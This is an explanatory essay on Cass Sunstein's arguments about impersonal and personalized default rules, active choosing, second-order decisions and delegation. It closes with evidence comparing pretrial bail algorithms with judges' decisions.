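# Cass Sunstein on personalized default rules and delegating choices to algorithms

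## Defaults, active choosing and the costs of deciding

Cass Sunstein is an American legal scholar at Harvard Law School and the co-author, with the economist Richard Thaler, of *Nudge* (2008), a book on how the design of a choice affects what people pick. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Much of his work since then concerns default rules. A default rule settles what happens to a person who does nothing, but leaves that person free to opt out. For example, an employer might put new staff into a pension plan unless they object. The usual alternative is active choosing, in which there is no default and people must state a choice. Sunstein asks when each serves people better, and his answer depends mostly on how much trouble it is to decide and how much harm comes from deciding badly.

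Sunstein developed this argument over about three years. The earliest version, *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012), is a draft dated November 5, 2012, which he prepared for a lecture at the British Academy the following March. The University of Pennsylvania Law Review then published *Deciding by Default* (2013). The two abstracts are nearly identical, but he slightly weakened one claim. He first wrote that personalized defaults, which use data to fit each person, have "almost all" of the advantages of active choosing, and later changed this to "most (not all)". He then used the title *Choosing Not to Choose* for both a Duke Law Journal article (2014) and an Oxford University Press book (2015).

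### Why defaults stick

In Germany, where people must sign up to donate their organs, about 12 percent consent. In Austria, where the law presumes consent unless people object, the figure is 99.9 percent. Sunstein takes these numbers from the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. The Austrian figure mostly counts people who never took a position, so it measures how few object rather than how many want to donate. Other cases involve people's own money. In two German communities that enrolled households automatically in green energy, participation was well over 90 percent, compared with about 1 percent in towns where households had to ask for it. New Jersey's default car insurance policy was once cheaper than Pennsylvania's and excluded the right to sue, which Pennsylvania's included. Drivers in both states could switch, but only about 20 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the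 right to sue, and 75 percent of Pennsylvanians kept it.

Sunstein offers three explanations for why people keep defaults, the first of which is inertia. Opting out requires people to think about a question, perhaps a dull or technical one, so they put it off. Even a tiny effort can matter. In a study of television audiences that he cites, a 10 percent rise in the popularity of one program brought a 2 to 3 percent rise in the audience for the next program on the same channel, though switching takes one press of a button.

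People may also read a default as advice. If an employer enrolls everyone in a particular pension plan, employees may naturally assume that someone sensible picked it. If this explanation is right, people who distrust the choice architect (whoever designs the setting in which others choose) should opt out far more often, which can be tested.

The default also sets the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. An employee who takes home $5,000 a month may refuse to have $200 of it moved into savings. If the same employee takes home $4,800 because $200 already goes into savings, he may resist any attempt to stop the saving.

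Sunstein ran his own experiment on this last point. He asked two groups of about 75 law students each to imagine a law firm job with a salary of $120,000. The first group had two weeks of vacation by law, and he asked for the most salary they would give up to get two more. The second group already had the extra two weeks under a state law that let them waive the right, and he asked for the least the firm would have to pay them to do so. The median answer was $6,000 in the first group and $13,000 in the second. Two weeks' pay at that salary is about $4,600.

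Around four first-year students said no sum would be enough. Sunstein left them out, and he points out that the true gap is therefore larger than the medians show. It can't be much larger, because four extra answers at the top of a group that size would move the median up by only about two places. Inertia can't explain the result, because both groups had to answer a question. That leaves the reference point, possibly mixed with endorsement, since the second group learned that the legislature had chosen to grant four weeks. The salaries were imaginary, so the size of the gap is less trustworthy than its direction.

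### When defaults fail

Defaults have less effect when people know what they want. In every American state, the default is that both spouses keep their names when they marry, yet about 80 percent of women change theirs. The issue is familiar to them, it is obvious when to act, and for many the change is part of the celebration, though Sunstein concedes that social pressure also contributes.

Extreme defaults also fail. In a British savings plan that John Beshears and colleagues studied, the default contribution was an unusually high 12 percent of pre-tax income. After a year, only about 25 percent of employees were still paying it, and about 60 percent had moved to a lower rate. Sunstein sees both a warning and some comfort in this, because people opt out when a default is bad enough, which limits where a designer can push them. But the employees who stayed at 12 percent tended to have lower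 incomes. He suggests that they had more to worry about or less confidence in their own judgment. The freedom to opt out, which is the main safeguard in his scheme, seems to have protected the poorer workers least.

A default can also fail because someone with money at stake works against it. In 2010 the Federal Reserve Board barred American banks from charging overdraft fees unless the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. It wanted to protect people, especially poorer customers, from what amounted to loans at interest rates as high as 7,000 percent. The legal scholar Lauren Willis found that customers left the new default in large numbers, although the evidence on savings plans suggested that most would stay with it. She showed that the banks brought this about by making it as easy to sign up as pressing a button at a cash machine, and by advertising and offering incentives. One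 bank described taking the coverage as keeping the account "working the same" and staying with the legal default as a change that would remove something. An employee told Willis that customers were scared of change and would sign up to avoid it.

So the banks had reversed the reference point by describing customers who did nothing as about to lose coverage, when under the rule those customers had none. Sunstein contrasts this with pensions, where providers welcome automatic enrollment and nobody has a reason to talk workers out of it. I think the most important lesson is that much of the best-known evidence that defaults work comes from settings where the firm that administers the default also gains from it.

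### Adding up the costs

Sunstein gives his most general test for when an institution should set a default and when it should make people choose in *Decisions about Decisions* (2023). The opening chapter, *Second-Order Decisions* (2023), covers strategies people adopt to avoid deciding case by case, including delegation. He recommends the strategy with the lowest sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the time, effort and distress of reaching a decision. Error costs are the harm from outcomes worse than the best available one, taking into account both the number and size of the errors. If deciding cost nothing, he notes, it would generally be best to work out every case on its merits.

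A hypothetical example shows how the test works. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers and two health plans, and being in the wrong plan costs a worker $500 a year. Choosing takes an hour, worth $30, and 5 percent of those who choose get it wrong. Active choosing then costs $30,000 in time and $25,000 in mistakes, or $55,000. Now suppose plan A suits 900 of the workers and the employer makes it the default. Of the 100 it doesn't suit, half notice and switch. Their time costs $1,500 and the other half's mistakes cost $25,000, so the default costs $26,500, less than half the cost of active choosing. But if plan A suits only 600 workers and half of the other 400 switch, the default costs $106,000, and the employer should ask workers to choose instead.

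That result depended entirely on the variety of the workforce, and variety is central to Sunstein's own list of conditions. An impersonal default, which is the same for everyone in a large group, works best when the subject is confusing and unfamiliar, when people would rather not choose, and when they are alike in the ways that matter. Active choosing works best when people differ, know the subject and like choosing, and when the choice architect is ignorant or self-interested. Sunstein's *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (2017) also considers learning, because a default teaches people nothing, which matters if they will face the same kind of choice again.

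Active choosing also overcomes inertia. When employers have required workers to say whether they want to save, more have saved than under opt-in plans, though fewer than under automatic enrollment. As an argument against active choosing, Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that richer people carry less responsibility for their own lives because others have already made so many decisions for them, and made them well. For most poor people, doing nothing leads to bad outcomes. Requiring them to make more choices adds to a burden that richer people don't carry.

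Active choosing is not always neutral either. In an experiment by Punam Anand Keller and colleagues, people were more likely to say they would get a flu shot when they had to tick yes or no than when they could only tick yes. The share rose again when ticking "no" meant declaring that they did not want to save $50. Wording like this steers people toward one option, somewhat as a default does.

The arithmetic above simplifies by putting a price on everything. Sunstein warns against taking the word "sum" literally, because there is "no simple metric along which to align the various considerations". Decision costs include boredom, anxiety, guilt and anticipated regret as well as time and money, and errors differ in kind. He also treats responsibility as separate from both decision costs and errors, since people sometimes want to be responsible for a decision that somebody else would make better.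 This is a large concession. The test gives an answer when one option does better on every count. But when a default would save people an hour of misery and leave a few of them badly insured, the test only identifies what a choice architect should consider, and weighing those things takes judgment.

### What counts as a good default

Sunstein proposes that whoever sets a default should pick the rule that most people would choose if they were adequately informed. He likes this standard partly because people can accept it whether they care most about efficiency, welfare, autonomy or fairness. If 80 percent of well-informed customers would choose green energy, that is a strong reason to enroll everyone and let the rest opt out.

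Finding out what informed people would choose is harder. Sunstein suggests comparing how many people opt out under different defaults. If 2 percent opt out of default A and 50 percent opt out of default B, A is probably better. The comparison helps because a low opt-out rate on its own could just reflect inertia.

Sunstein then qualifies the majority rule. If 55 percent of informed people slightly prefer A, while the other 45 percent strongly prefer B because of their unusual situation, he would probably choose B as the default. This is sensible, but it means weighing gains and losses instead of counting people, so the choice architect must know how strongly people feel as well as what they want. An architect who knows so little that he would do better to ask people outright is unlikely to know that.

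If a choice harms third parties, their interests also count, and serious harm may call for a mandate with no opt-out. Some informed preferences also can't justify a government default. For example, most American brides take their husband's name, but a state that changed their names automatically would be discriminating.

### Requiring people to choose

In a short discussion paper, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein argues that requiring people to choose is often paternalistic, even though those who distrust defaults often see active choosing as the way to avoid paternalism. He calls an institution paternalistic when it doubts that people's own choices will promote their welfare and tries to influence those choices for their own good. An employee may not want to choose a retirement plan because she is busy, afraid of getting it wrong, or unwilling to live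 with the regret. If her employer makes her choose anyway because it thinks choosing is good for her, it is paternalistic by this definition, since it overrides her preference for her own benefit.

The standard objections to paternalism then apply. John Stuart Mill held that individuals know their own interests better than any official does. If so, they presumably also know when a decision isn't worth their time. The objection based on autonomy applies too, since handing a decision to someone else is one way of exercising autonomy.

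Whether it is paternalistic to require people to choose depends on the reason for the requirement. A state that makes drivers say whether they will donate organs is trying to help other people, so it isn't being paternalistic. A shop that requires customers to choose their own shoes usually isn't either, though Sunstein thinks even a free market becomes paternalistic if its defenders want it in order to make people self-reliant. He also accepts that some choices may be impossible to give away, such as a vote or one's liberty, and perhaps the choice of a spouse or a religion. People can also be wrong to avoid choosing, because they may dread the immediate effort and undervalue what they would learn from it.

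Sunstein proposes a compromise he calls simplified active choosing, which asks people whether they want to choose or would rather take the default. A phone company might let new customers either accept the settings that suit most people or go through the list themselves. He admits that even this puts a question to people who didn't want one, but the burden is light.

The argument works well for people who have said they don't want to choose, but it is weaker for the far larger number who have said nothing. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to infer that many of them would decline to choose if asked, yet in a footnote he distinguishes choosing not to choose from simply not choosing, as procrastinators do. His first explanation of why people stay with defaults was inertia. Some of those who stay have therefore delegated nothing, and their behavior under a default can't show that they wanted to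 avoid choosing.

### Steering people who don't notice

The most common complaint about defaults is that they influence people without their knowledge. Sunstein cites Riccardo Rebonato, Edward Glaeser and others on the worry that choice architects exploit human weaknesses when they rely on inertia or loss aversion. BloombergQuint's *Don't Underrate the Power of the Default Option* (2017) reported on two research teams who found that business executives, doctors and law students do not understand how powerful defaults are. Sunstein himself once accepted three free months of magazines from his credit card company, then paid full price for years for magazines he didn't like. He canceled only when he was about to take a government job and a pay cut.

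On the other side, Sunstein cites an experiment on end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who told people that a default was in place and that the designers had picked it because defaults affect decisions. Their choices hardly changed. Sunstein takes this as a sign that people aren't uncomfortable with defaults, but it may equally mean that a warning doesn't help people resist them. The experiment does show that defaults can work without secrecy, which removes one excuse for keeping them secret, and Sunstein agrees that automatic enrollment can be manipulative if nobody clearly tells people they are being enrolled.

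Sunstein's main reply is that choices always have some background. A form has to list something first, and when a contract doesn't cover a point, some rule has to fill the gap. Since any default will influence people, he says the question is which one is best. He extends the point to active choosing, because somebody must still decide what happens to a person who refuses to answer.

The claim that defaults are inevitable is a successful reply to anyone who imagines a world without them. It is a weaker reply to a critic who objects to a particular default and wants people to be asked instead, and Sunstein treats active choosing as a qualification to the claim. A court has to apply some rule when an employment contract never mentions dismissal. But an employer with a new pension plan can ask staff to choose on a form, so it has to defend a default by comparing the burdens that the default and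 the form would each place on them.

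## Personalized default rules and when they do better

An employer that knows something about each of its workers can use a personalized default, putting each worker in the plan that seems to suit them instead of giving everyone the same default or requiring everyone to choose. Workers who disagree can switch. In his 2012 draft, Sunstein wrote that accurate personalized defaults have significant advantages over active choosing and produce benefits "without real costs", provided that the choice architect is trustworthy and people can opt out.

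That is too strong, as he partly admits in a footnote about the loss of learning. The word "accurate" also matters a great deal, because a personalized default is a prediction about what suits someone and is only as good as the evidence behind it.

### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence for setting a personalized default is what the person chose before. A travel website that knows where a customer likes to sit and how she pays can fill in both for her next booking. It can update these defaults as her habits change, in principle every day or even every hour. Sunstein compares this to one member of a couple ordering for the other at a restaurant. The comparison is a little awkward for him, because he also cites Joel Waldfogel's book *Scroogenomics* as a sign that people often misjudge what their families and friends like.

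Some of what looks like a past choice is an earlier default that nobody changed, and Sunstein believes this kind of inertia is powerful. He paid for years for magazines he disliked, and a program that inferred his tastes from those payments would probably have signed him up for more. Investments raise the same problem. *Defaulting Investors Toward Sustainability* (Hornuf, Merkle and Zeisberger, 2026) reports a field experiment in which the effect of a default toward sustainable investments persisted in the long run. Yet few of the investors surveyed afterwards were willing to give up meaningful returns for sustainability. Anyone who took those portfolios as proof of strong green values would be wrong about many of their owners.

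A choice architect can also extrapolate from one area to another. Someone who guarded her privacy when she bought health insurance may want strict privacy settings elsewhere. Amazon extrapolates less when it suggests a new author to a customer who likes mysteries. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, a report on a talk by Sunstein at the University of Pennsylvania, cites these suggestions as an example of personalized defaults. His draft more carefully treats them as closer to advice, because a customer who does nothing buys nothing. People can ignore a bad suggestion, but a bad default may keep costing them money until they notice it.

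When there is no record of a person's own choices, a default can be based on group traits such as age and income. A 60-year-old and a 30-year-old might start with different retirement investments, for example. Even a crude version can work well, as it did with American school lunches. Many poor children were missing out on free meals because the application was too difficult, so the program let school districts enroll needy children directly. According to The Regulatory Review, one such rule brought in up to a quarter of a million more children. It helped that the districts sorted children by need, which is also what entitles a child to the meals, whereas age is a less direct guide to which pension someone should have.

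The three kinds of evidence can be combined. In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, Porat and Strahilevitz propose default terms for contracts and wills that would depend on a person's personality, characteristics and past behavior.

### A pension default set by age

As evidence that defaults based on group traits can work, Sunstein cites a pension study by the economists Goda and Manchester (2010), *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*. They studied a large non-profit employer that changed its pension in 2002. The old plan paid a benefit set by a formula. Under the new one, the employer paid into an account for each worker, who bore the investment risk. Employees had one chance to choose between the plans and could not switch later. Those who did nothing moved to the new plan if they were under 45 and stayed in the old one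 if they were 45 or over.

This age limit let the researchers measure the default's effect. Workers aged 44 and 46 are much alike, so if their choices differ sharply, the default is the likely reason. Among 353 workers within five years of the limit, being under 45 raised the chance of ending up in the new plan by about 60 percentage points.

Sunstein describes this result loosely when he writes that defaults which respect diversity can increase the probability of enrollment in the default plan "by 60 percent". He writes percent where he means percentage points, and the figure measures how much a default affects enrollment, whether or not the plan suits the people enrolled. An employer that had assigned the two plans the wrong way round might have seen an equally large increase.

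The evidence that sorting by age helps workers comes from a simulation instead. Goda and Manchester estimated what each plan would be worth to workers of each age, accounting for investment risk and the chance of leaving the job early. Contributions made early in a career have decades to grow, which favors the new plan for young workers. The researchers then looked for the age limit that gave the default plans the highest total value, assuming everyone kept the default. They did this for several levels of risk aversion, from 0 (indifferent to risk) to 10 (very averse). The table shows how many of the 925 workers each policy would put in the wrong plan.

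| Risk aversion | Best age limit | Wrong plan if all get the old one | Wrong plan if all get the new one | Wrong plan if age decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 344 | 581 | 9 |
| 2 | 47 | 462 | 463 | 6 |
| 5 | 36 | 143 | 782 | 9 |
| 10 | None (old plan for all) | 0 | 925 | 0 |

At a risk aversion of 2, either uniform default would put half the workers in the plan that was worse for them. Those workers would lose an average of 42 percent of the value of their better plan if everyone got the old plan, and 34 percent if everyone got the new one. If the default depended on age, six workers would lose about 4 percent each. The age limit of 45 that the employer used was close to the best one, unless its workers were quite averse to risk.

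These results are impressive, but they rest on assumptions that favor age-based defaults. The model assumes that all workers are equally averse to risk and that the employer knows how averse they are. When Goda and Manchester let the employer misjudge risk aversion by one point, 13 to 16 percent of workers landed in the wrong plan, with an average loss of 10 to 13 percent. When they let risk aversion vary at random between workers, 12 percent landed in the wrong plan, with an average loss of 14 percent. That is still better than most of the uniform defaults in the table, so age seems to have been a good basis for a default here.

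Another employer couldn't assume the same limit would be best. If the old plan's formula had been half as generous, the best limit at a risk aversion of 2 would have been 57 instead of 47. The "very large gains" that Sunstein mentions are projections, since the researchers did not follow these workers into retirement.

### When personalizing pays

A made-up example, not Sunstein's, shows what a personalized default has to achieve under his test of decision and error costs. Suppose plan A suits 60 people out of 100 and plan B suits the other 40. The error cost of being in the wrong plan is 100 per person. The decision cost of choosing, in time and worry, is 20 per person, and 10 of those who choose pick the wrong plan. Nobody opts out of a default.

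If everyone gets plan A, 40 people are in the wrong plan and the cost is 4,000. Active choosing costs 3,000, of which 2,000 is effort and 1,000 is mistakes. A personalized default that is right for 85 people costs 1,500, before counting data collection and lost privacy. If those cost more than 15 a person, the total rises above 3,000 and active choosing is better.

Now suppose plan A suits 95 of the 100. Giving it to everyone costs 500, which is less than the personalized default would cost even if the data were free. Giving everyone plan A amounts to predicting that it suits each person, and that prediction is right 95 percent of the time. Personalizing is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than the best single default, and by enough to cover the cost of the data. Whether an accuracy of 85 percent is useful therefore depends on how much people differ.

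Assuming that nobody opts out also overstates the gain from personalizing. If half of the people in the wrong plan notice and switch, at a cost of 20 each, the single default in the first case costs 2,400 and the personalized one 900. The gain from personalizing falls from 25 to 15 a person. Sunstein rightly insists that opting out should be easy, but personalizing adds less as opting out gets easier.

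### Data, privacy and self-interest

A website that sees its customers make the same choices again and again can gather the data it needs with almost no effort and make each customer's usual choice the default. But a person who has just bought a new computer may have left no record of how much privacy she wants, and in such cases Sunstein thinks a personalized default is unlikely to be feasible. In a talk in early 2014, he presented personalized defaults as still crude and short of data, according to Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center.

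On privacy, Sunstein distinguishes between what a choice architect knows and what it tells others. Readers of silly science fiction may not mind that a bookseller knows their taste, but they may object if it shares that information. Sunstein would probably ban sharing where people object, and he accepts that this would make personalized defaults harder to produce. The ban would presumably limit extrapolation most, because another company often holds the useful data.

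He also suggests using active choosing for privacy settings. Alternatively, a choice architect that knows someone is fiercely private could give her protective settings by default. This second idea is partly circular, because the architect has to observe her quite closely to learn how much she values privacy.

Active choosing avoids that problem only if people choose. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin ran a field experiment with banners asking website visitors to accept cookies, and many users dismissed the banner without choosing, which left them with a default. Sunstein considered a stricter version, in which a browser wouldn't let people continue until they answered. Everyone would then answer, but people in a hurry might click whatever was quickest. In the cookie experiment, hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly shifted users toward the easier ones to reach.

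Users accepted all cookies more than half the time when the banners weren't designed to steer them. But they still refused often, so Sunstein is probably right that asking people would lead to more privacy than a browser that allows tracking unless they object.

How well a default rule works also depends on whether the choice architect can be trusted. Sunstein describes negative option marketing, in which a customer accepts something free, such as a night in a hotel, and the company quietly enrolls her in a program that costs $15 a month. He expects companies that set many bad defaults to lose business to competitors, though less reliably when the charge is in the fine print.

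Better data could make this worse. A company that can predict which plan suits a customer can probably also predict which customers never check their bills. Bad personalized defaults would also be harder to catch. A regulator who finds that a uniform default is a bad deal has found the problem for every customer, but may have to examine thousands of cases to see a pattern when each customer gets a different default.

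### More of the same

Sunstein worries that defaults based on past choices will keep giving people what they already like. He therefore tends to prefer active choosing for music, food and news, where people benefit from trying new things. In *Affording Choice*, a review of the 2015 book, the legal scholar Ryan Doerfler argues that Sunstein is far too cautious. A film service could, he says, build variety into its default, for instance by making 2 percent of its selections recent Scandinavian films, and let customers adjust the mix. Doerfler adds that people who choose for themselves often don't explore much either. Faced with more films than they can consider, they filter by genre or settle for another James Bond film.

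Doerfler's point about how people really choose is the stronger of the two. Sunstein himself compares arrangements by their results, so he should compare a default with the choices that tired people actually make. However, Doerfler gives no evidence on how much people explore in either case, and such evidence is needed to show that a default does better.

Building in variety is also a good idea for films, where a bad pick wastes only an evening. Sunstein had already touched on the idea in his 2012 draft, which mentions that friends may assume a person will want the same kinds of variety as before. Doerfler goes further by including things the person has never tried. Variety is harder to build into news, because somebody has to decide which unfamiliar views count, and readers may not trust whoever does. A company also may not want its customers to explore if it earns more from giving them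 what they already like.

Doerfler is less convincing about voting. Sunstein rejects a system that would automatically cast people's votes for the party they chose last time, because voters are supposed to think about the candidates and take part, though he concedes that many don't. Doerfler replies that people are inattentive because they are overburdened, and asks why a default that predicts their preferences shouldn't add their input. One answer is that the government would run, or at least supervise, the system that predicts whether voters want to keep it, and would have a strong interest in the result.

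### Predictive shopping

In the book, Sunstein also considers "predictive shopping", in which a seller sends people goods it expects them to buy, and charges them, before they have ordered anything. They can send back what they don't want. *Sunstein, Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), a post on the blog Reading the Markets, reports his nationwide survey about a bookseller that did this. In the survey, 71 percent disapproved of the seller enrolling people automatically, and 59 percent would decline to join even a voluntary program. Sunstein sees the most value in automating choices that are both difficult and unpleasant, such as health insurance and retirement plans. Many people enjoy choosing books, and household staples are dull to buy but take little effort.

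The survey therefore asked about a product for which Sunstein's own argument gives people little reason to want predictive shopping. They might be keener to have help with insurance, but a mistake there is much harder to undo than buying an unwanted novel, which customers can return. The workers whom Goda and Manchester studied could never change their pension plan. Predictions would therefore have to be much more accurate in the cases where Sunstein thinks they would be most useful.

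Sunstein also asked about a home monitor that would buy household goods when they ran out. Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly liked the idea, while a nationally representative sample was far less receptive. He suggested that young people may be more comfortable with such technology. Doerfler points out that Harvard students are also much richer, and so have less to fear from an automatic charge. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47 percent of Americans couldn't cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. People in that position may need to put off buying toilet paper until they are paid.

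The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the students differ from other Americans in both age and wealth. Still, Doerfler has found a gap in the case for personalized defaults. The monitor could correctly predict what a family needs and still overdraw the family's bank account by ordering on the wrong day. If poorer people refuse such services for that reason, the services will mostly save time for people who are already well off, although Sunstein hopes that good defaults will help the poor most. A monitor that checked the family's bank balance first might solve the problem, but the family would have to let the seller see its finances.

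## When to hand a decision to another person, an institution or an algorithm

A family that lets a home monitor order its groceries makes one decision to avoid deciding each week what to buy. In a 1998 working paper, published as a journal article the next year, Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called this a second-order decision, meaning a strategy people choose in advance to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. The opening chapter of Sunstein's book *Decisions about Decisions* keeps the paper's title and most of its scheme. The book's title is a little odd, since the two had written that second-order decisions are not exactly decisions about decisions.

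### Thinking now or thinking later

People can adopt a firm rule, follow a routine, take small reversible steps, flip a coin, or delegate. They can also adopt a presumption, a rule that gives way to a good enough reason. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compared presumptions to default rules because a presumption lets a person act without first finding out whether the case is unusual. Sunstein sorts all these strategies by how much thought they take in advance and at the moment of choice.

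| | Little thought at the moment | Much thought at the moment |
|---|---|---|
| **Little thought in advance** | Low-Low: flipping a coin | Low-High: delegating to a friend or an expert |
| **Much thought in advance** | High-Low: a firm rule, such as no alcohol before dinner | High-High: agonizing at both stages over whether to leave a marriage |

Writing a rule is worth the effort when many similar decisions lie ahead or when other people need to plan around them. Small steps, which Sunstein puts in the Low-Low group, suit people who know too little to write a good rule. He cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of an imaginary region through measures such as drilling wells and immunizing children. Most caused disasters because they missed the side effects, and the few who did well took small, reversible steps. High-High, which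 requires hard thought at both stages, is usually a mistake, though Sunstein allows that it may be right for a decision to start a war or leave a marriage.

Delegation is Low-High when handing over a decision is easy but leaves the hard thinking to somebody else, possibly one's own future self. A couple who put off deciding whether to have another child may be leaving the question to their future selves, who will know more. It is Low-Low when the person who receives the decision can also make it easily. For years Sunstein politely asked a friend where he would like to have lunch, until the friend said he hated deciding. If Sunstein can pick a restaurant without much thought, leaving the choice to him takes little effort from either of them.

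The table covers only effort. Flipping a coin is as easy for choosing a surgeon as for choosing a dessert, so anyone using the table must still ask how bad the mistakes would be. Sunstein uses his test of decision and error costs for that, and he concludes that no strategy is best in the abstract. Elijah Millgram writes in his review, *Decisions About Decisions* (2025), that a philosopher's first impression will be that the book surveys the ways people make decisions without "a cohesive metatheory" to connect them, though he adds that this might be a misimpression. The description seems fair for the opening chapter, which gives people a good list of things to consider but leaves the weighing to them.

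### Choosing and controlling a delegate

Sunstein recommends considering delegation when a trustworthy delegate with enough time and skill is available and the person has some reason not to decide alone. She may lack information, dislike the task or know that she gives in to temptation. A legislature may delegate because it can't agree, or because it expects interest groups to push it toward a bad decision.

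Some people delegate to avoid responsibility, which Sunstein thinks is sometimes a good reason and sometimes a bad one. The political thinker Jean Bodin defended independent judges partly because a king could blame them for necessary but unpopular decisions. People defend independent central banks on similar grounds. But legislators can also require "reasonable regulation" of pesticides, leave an agency to work out what that means, and let it take the blame. Sunstein gives no rule for telling these cases apart. One test would be whether the delegate's distance from voters improves the decision or only hides who made it.

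Delegation can also be unfair to the delegate. Sunstein sees a question of equality when a husband leaves every decision about the household and children to his wife, even if both agree to it. He thinks it matters a great deal whether the delegate is free to refuse. A parent who hands over the whole problem of a child's drinking may be abandoning the other parent.

A delegate may also make mistakes, waste time or pursue its own aims, and experts are especially hard to check because their technical advice can hide value judgments. Sunstein suggests making the delegate an adviser with no final say, or keeping the power to end the arrangement. He thinks it may be enough for the delegate to know that this power exists. This safeguard depends on the delegator paying attention, which Sunstein failed to do with his unwanted magazines.

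Finding a good delegate also takes effort. For a small decision, the search may be more trouble than deciding.

### Regulation as delegation

The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill and Sunstein applied this reasoning to government in *Regulation as Delegation* (2015). They proposed treating rules on matters such as retirement savings, fuel economy and consumer credit as if citizens had delegated those decisions to the government as their agent. A rule is easier to justify if informed citizens would have handed over the decision. A car buyer who can't estimate ten years of fuel costs might well leave fuel standards to an agency staffed by engineers, but he would be less willing if carmakers controlled the agency.

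The delegation is only hypothetical, however. Nobody asked the car buyer, and he can't dismiss the agency as he could a financial adviser. In his chapter on second-order decisions, Sunstein himself calls it paternalism when society takes over people's decisions without their consent because it expects them to err. So the idea can't show that people agreed to a regulation, but officials can use it to check one by asking whose interests they serve and whether they know more than the people they regulate.

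### Judges and the bail algorithm

Handing a decision to an algorithm combines two of Sunstein's strategies, because the user delegates and the designers do their thinking in advance, as they would when writing a rule. Sunstein argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms avoid noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. He thinks they can also reduce bias, or error in a consistent direction, because they use statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. He accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it.

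Sunstein discussed bail at length in a March 2023 lecture, which the blog of the American Philosophical Association published as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*. To decide whether to release a defendant before trial, an American judge has to predict whether that person will flee or, in some places, commit a crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, built an algorithm that made this prediction from information available at the hearing. In their simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

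Such a comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, however, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges released, hypothetically jail the riskiest of them, and compare the outcome with stricter judges' results.

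Judges did badly with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5 percent of those the algorithm ranked in the top 1 percent for risk. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to return to court, and police rearrested 62.7 percent. Sunstein attributes this to what he calls Current Offense Bias, in which judges give too much weight to the current charge. They treat a high-risk defendant as safe if the charge is minor, and a low-risk one as dangerous if the charge is serious. The name makes the finding sound more developed than it is, since by his own account the researchers gave it two brief sentences.

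Other evidence suggests that human judgment goes wrong in predictable ways. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed in their mugshots, even after controlling for race and other demographics. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, reports that doctors show Current Symptom Bias when deciding whom to test for heart attacks. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, compared lay people with algorithms at predicting who would reoffend. The two did about equally well on one dataset, and the algorithms did better on three others. The gap was wider when people didn't learn right away whether each prediction was correct, which is usually the case for judges.

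A judge might still have good reasons to depart from the algorithm, such as a special concern about violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime also fell in their simulations, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he found that at least 32 percent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximizing expected utility, which roughly means that no consistent way of weighing the risks of release against the harms of jail would explain their decisions. This finding supports a narrower claim than Sunstein's statement that the algorithm does much better "along every dimension that matters".

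### What judges do with the advice

In the bail simulation, an algorithm replaced the judges, but courts usually give judges a score and let them decide. Stuart Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but argues that public-sector algorithms have produced more complicated results than the theory suggests. He also doubts that algorithms eliminate noise, because people can measure the inputs wrongly and some systems don't always give the same output for the same input.

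A formula that always gives the same score for the same inputs can still produce noisy ratings if officials judge those inputs differently. *Who decides?* (Lisa Camner McKay, 2025) describes a risk score that Kentucky introduced in 2011, which added two points for a history of drug or alcohol abuse and classed a defendant with 14 points as high-risk. Two officials who interpreted the same man's past differently could give him 12 points or 14, and so put him in different categories.

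Kentucky's judges also paid limited attention to the ratings at first. The system rated 90 percent of cases low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 percent. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for those two groups. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk line, who now got the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not. Lenient decisions rose by 50 percent below the line and didn't change above it, although the predictions were the same as before.

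Albright thinks the judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame if something went wrong. Bodin's king wanted the same protection. In Kentucky, this protection may have corrected a distortion, since a judge may face public anger for wrongly releasing someone, while nobody can tell when a judge has wrongly jailed someone.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied a US city where judges could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the judges rejected 12 percent of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of those to detain high-risk ones. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

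The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked, such as whether a defendant abused drugs or could afford bail. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony. So Sunstein seems to be right about most judges, but a court that let the algorithm decide everything would lose the judgment of its best ones.

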